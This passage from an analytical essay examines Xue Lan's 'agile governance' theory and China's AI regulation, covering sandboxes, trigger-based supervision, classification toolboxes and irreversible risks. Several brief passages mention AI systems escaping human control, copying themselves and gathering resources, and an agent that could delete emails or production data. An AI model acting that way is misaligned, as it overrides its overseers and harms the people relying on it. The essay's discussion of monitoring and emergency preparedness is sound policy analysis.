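Chen Jing and Hong Wei (2020), in *试验还是实验?*, argue that China's policy pilots are not experimentalist governance. One reason is that experimentalist governance has its own system of peer review, in which those running the experiments must explain their results to one another. Chinese pilots developed under different institutions and take many forms. Xu applies the term more broadly, including China's financial sandboxes and its 17 national test zones for self-driving cars. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but peer review also has a practical effect. Local officials have little reason to publicize a pilot that has gone badly, and review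 by their peers makes the result harder to hide.

In agile governance as Xue describes it, a single regulator can revise one rule over time, without needing local variety or peer review. This is simpler and probably faster, but the regulator learns less from each revision. If accidents fall after a city changes its ride-hailing rule, the new rule may be the cause, or the platform may have improved its app that month. Comparing the city with another that has a different rule would help the regulator tell which explanation is right.

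### Sandboxes and triggers in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, includes two of the tools that fit this way of regulating. Its outline proposes both sandbox supervision and trigger-based supervision for emerging industries, which no earlier plan had done, according to Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi's *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) calls the plan a central orienting document for policy through 2030.

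Huang and Qin, of the Communist Party school in Beijing, explain how sandboxes and trigger-based supervision would work for electric cars. A sandbox suits technology whose risks nobody knows yet, such as advanced self-driving or solid-state batteries. The regulator limits the area, the number of vehicles and the length of the test, and writes standards while it runs. Trigger-based supervision is for established technology. The regulator sets thresholds in advance for problems such as accidents, complaints or defects, and leaves companies alone while they stay below them. A company that crosses one gets a warning, then an order to fix the problem, and eventually a recall or a penalty.

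Xue may have had some influence on this, but the plan's wording gives no evidence of it. He advises the State Council, and Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, lists regulatory sandboxes among the institutions that AI needs. But that speech appeared four months after the plan, and Huang and Qin do not cite him. Sandboxes were also well known before the plan. Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, China's central bank began its own trials in 2019, and a scheme for car safety followed in 2022.

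Trigger-based supervision is the more interesting of the two tools for the theory, because it answers much of the complaint that firms cannot plan. A company can read the thresholds and know what will prompt the regulator to intervene. Huang and Qin acknowledge that their study does little to measure how well either tool works. Choosing what to measure is a further difficulty, which better data alone would not solve. Danke might well have stayed below any threshold based on accidents or defects until shortly before it failed. A limit on prepaid rent would have caught the problem earlier, but someone would first have had to realise that prepaid rent needed watching.

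## How the theory was applied to artificial intelligence

Agile governance entered Chinese AI policy two months before Xue and Zhao published their paper. On 17 June 2019, a national expert committee chaired by Xue issued eight principles for responsible AI, the eighth of which was agile governance. Xue was therefore probably working on AI at about the same time as he was developing the theory for ride-hailing and shared bicycles.

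### The eighth principle

In DigiChina's English *Translation* (2019), the eighth principle calls for people to respect the natural laws of AI's development, and to look for and resolve risks while promoting innovation. They should also keep improving their technical methods and management, apply the principles throughout a product's life, and "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI".

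The eighth principle omits much of the theory, including making rules quickly, issuing them before they are complete, and the tools a regulator might use. Two of the other principles, on shared responsibility and open collaboration, cover some of what the paper says about relationships between government and firms. But the committee addressed all eight to everyone involved in AI, including developers and users, and attached no penalties. A company could follow the eighth principle without any action by a regulator.

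The call to anticipate future risks seems to conflict with the paper's starting premise that nobody can predict an emerging industry's path. The two are compatible if anticipating a risk requires less than predicting it. A city can prepare for an earthquake without knowing when one will come, and Xue, who has worked on crisis management, would be familiar with that kind of planning.

### The 2024 toolbox

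The main later development of the theory is *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能敏捷治理实践), a paper by Xue, Jia and Zhao published in *Chinese Public Administration* in March 2024. The three had done a lot to spread the idea of agile governance, but they concede that although agility had become a consensus idea in AI governance, scholars had not worked out systematically which paths, mechanisms and tools would make regulation agile in practice.

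They write that many reformers had turned to classification because bureaucracies cope badly with uncertainty. Under classified regulation (分类监管), a regulator sorts activities by type of risk and uses a separate set of tools for each type.

Xue and colleagues built their version by comparing how businesses develop and how technology advances in several fields of AI, and by reviewing how other countries govern each field. From this they derived the key dimensions for sorting risks and a "full-spectrum" policy toolbox. A regulator would classify an industry by its characteristics, then choose a combination of tools from the matching part of the toolbox.

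Classification probably suits a bureaucracy because hierarchies handle standard cases better than new ones. An official may not know how dangerous a new AI product is, but can usually tell what it does, who supplies it and how quickly it is spreading. An approved set of tools also gives the official some protection from blame and makes the 2019 idea of matching institutions to an industry more concrete, since officials no longer have to work out every match from scratch.

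The classification scheme makes governance somewhat less agile. If a technology no longer fits its class, officials who follow the scheme will choose the wrong tools until someone revises the scheme. General-purpose models make this problem worse because the same model can draft a letter, advise a patient or look for weaknesses in a bank's software. Starting from the characteristics of an industry makes sense for self-driving cars but works less well for a model that dozens of industries use.

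At the China Development Forum in March 2026, Xue indicated how he would handle agents, a new kind of AI that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. His example was OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he cited an evaluation of 3,984 "skills", or add-ons, for OpenClaw that found security problems in 36.8% of them. He also warned that agents can go wrong in how they reason, act, perceive and remember.

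Xue wanted regulators to pay attention to what an AI agent does as well as what it writes, and to adjust the limits on it over time. He proposed restricting agents' permissions and monitoring them throughout, so that people can check, interrupt and trace their actions. He also proposed tiered, tolerant supervision, in which the leeway would presumably depend on the tier. The technical proposals may matter more to the theory than the tiers, because regulators can learn from an agent's mistakes only if someone can see and stop them, which the monitoring would make possible.

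OpenClaw had already spread by then. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recount that Chinese technology companies and local governments had adopted it widely before central regulators stepped in. The regulators then moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The fast, limited restriction is close to what agile governance recommends, but it is less reassuring that government offices were among the early users.

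### How much influence the theory has had

In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues call agile governance the "dominant governance framework" in China's academic system. Their evidence is the 2024 paper, which other scholars had cited more than 80 times. They say the 2024 paper sets out the intellectual foundation of China's "classified and graded" approach to regulation.

The paper's eighty citations are evidence that scholars know it, but not that its framework dominates. The claim about foundations also goes further than Xue and colleagues, who described classification as something reformers were already trying. Two of the six people who wrote the assessment work at Tsinghua, Xue's university, so the assessment isn't entirely independent.

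Other Chinese scholars do treat the idea as important. The 2024 article *Artificial Intelligence Risk Governance* lists it as one of six mature models for governing AI risk; the others are based on regulation, innovation, self-government, markets and central control. It describes China as gradually moving towards agile governance. Wang Songlei (2025), in *Toward Agile Governance*, urges China to make the same move. Both treat agile governance as something China has not yet achieved, so "dominant" may describe what scholars recommend better than what the state does.

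Officials have adopted the phrase "agile governance." According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, one way a national framework proposed to achieve its aims was by "identifying and mitigating risks with agile governance." A State Council white paper on national security, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, pairs agile governance with "tiered management" for emerging technologies such as AI. In China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, calls for agile governance that sets safety red lines and leaves room for trial and error.

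Xue was well placed to help with this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts him among the "key policy entrepreneurs" in Chinese AI. But none of these documents shows which words came from him, and officials could also have drawn on the Forum's version of the idea.

The term "agile governance" has spread more widely than the method. Zhang and colleagues report that the Asia Society, an American organisation, found no Chinese regulation that had formally set up a risk classification comparable to the one in the European Union's AI Act. The Asia Society also found that, in practice, the government's first concern was controlling information. The closest official parallel to the 2024 toolbox is in the non-binding national AI safety framework, which grades risks by where and on what scale people use a system, and by how intelligent it is.

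In *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, Zhu (2026) identifies six main groups of stakeholders. Zhu finds that the groups share an interest in building up China's AI capabilities, compete over the agenda for responsible AI, and clash over the governance of generative AI. Zhu sees a shift towards multi-stakeholder participation, but concludes that whether the agile approach stays immature or becomes a sustainable model that others might follow depends on trust between the groups.

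This assessment is more useful than a citation count because it shows where the theory is under strain. Xue wants regulators and companies to cooperate instead of playing cat and mouse. This will be easy while everyone wants the industry to grow. Judging by Zhu's evidence, it becomes hard over rules for generative AI, where agile governance most needs cooperation.

### Errors that cannot be undone

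In a speech published in July 2026, Xue compared today's large language models to the engines of early cars. He said that for a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were mostly status symbols for the rich. Roads, filling stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights came later, as cars became part of ordinary life. He concluded that a technology and the society around it adapt to each other.

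The history of the car supports agile governance, because a crash could kill several people but left everyone else able to learn from it and improve the rules. Trial and error depends on errors staying at roughly that scale. If a single error causes vast and irreversible damage, the regulator has no chance to revise the rule.

Advanced AI may produce errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways it could cause a catastrophe. Someone could use it to learn how to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system could escape its creators' control, copy itself and gather resources. The economist Christopher Pissarides, speaking on a panel with Xue at the China Development Forum, warned that governing AI's risks late could easily cause irreversible harm. He also opposed excessive regulation, and suggested that high-risk applications be tested in a sandbox and released only once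 a regulator approves.

In an interview with *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge. Societies once had decades to absorb a new technology, he said, but one can now arrive "like a tsunami". He called advance preparation "essential" and said past experience would not be enough to solve new problems.

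That last remark is hard to reconcile with the speech about cars, which appeared at almost the same time. It also concedes a lot, because Xue's theory relies on learning from experience. Elsewhere in the interview he praised China for quickly introducing laws when a problem emerges. That approach is useful for dealing with fake videos, but it would do little against a system that had already escaped control.

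At the end of April 2026, Xue explained agile governance to a panel on AI's existential risks that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a transcript from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, records him saying that regulators should act quickly even if they leave some holes, because they "can update later anyway". He also said they should avoid heavy punishment when a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests".

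The exception seems intended for cases like loss of control, but the word "clear" weakens it. Minutes earlier, Xue had told the panel that people may be unable to foresee AI's risks. If he is right, the worst dangers could be among the least clear, and a regulator who waits for clarity may act too late. Heavy punishment is also poorly suited to irreversible harm, because it comes afterwards and deters only a company that expects to survive and be punished.

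Xue seems willing to go much further on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence* gives the text of a 2025 statement calling for a ban on its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* reports that the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, speaking beside Xue on the Capitol Hill panel, named Xue as one of the people behind the statement. In the *People's Daily* interview, Xue also said that humanity must avoid the stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers.

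Such a ban is close to the opposite of agile governance. Tolerant supervision lets a new business go ahead until officials find a reason to stop it, while the statement would stop developers until there is good reason to let them go ahead. Xue can consistently hold both views, because a person may favour trial and error for delivery apps but not for superintelligence. But then his best answer to the objection is that agile governance does not apply to the hardest cases, and the theory needs a rule for identifying them.

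Emergency planning could keep more of the theory. In 2024 Xue signed an international statement calling on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", and on Capitol Hill he suggested that China and the United States work on protocols for emergencies. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test their models at set intervals for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and decide in advance what safeguards each level of capability requires. This resembles the trigger-based supervision in China's latest five-year plan, except that a test result, rather than a run of accidents, sets off the response. Regulators could revise the tests and thresholds as they learned, without needing a disaster first.

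Such a scheme depends on companies running honest tests, and companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 13 Chinese AI developers in which only three had published the results of their risk evaluations. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies from various countries promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so, including all three of the Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues name. The partnership with companies that Xue recommends would need to be backed by binding duties.

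China already imposes duties of that sort to address a different danger. Xue cited the country's 2023 measures on generative AI to the Capitol Hill panel as an example of rules that respond to new technology. Zhang and colleagues describe the same measures as pre-emptive. A company whose model could influence public opinion must register the model and pass a security assessment before release, partly by showing that the model upholds "core socialist values". So the Chinese state can act before harm occurs when it considers the danger serious enough. Zhang and colleagues want the state to extend these requirements to catastrophic risks.

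Regulators deciding where such requirements should apply would do better to ask whether an error could be undone than whether the danger is clear, because the first question is often easier to answer. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, cannot recall them. A regulator can know this on the day of release, even if nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is.
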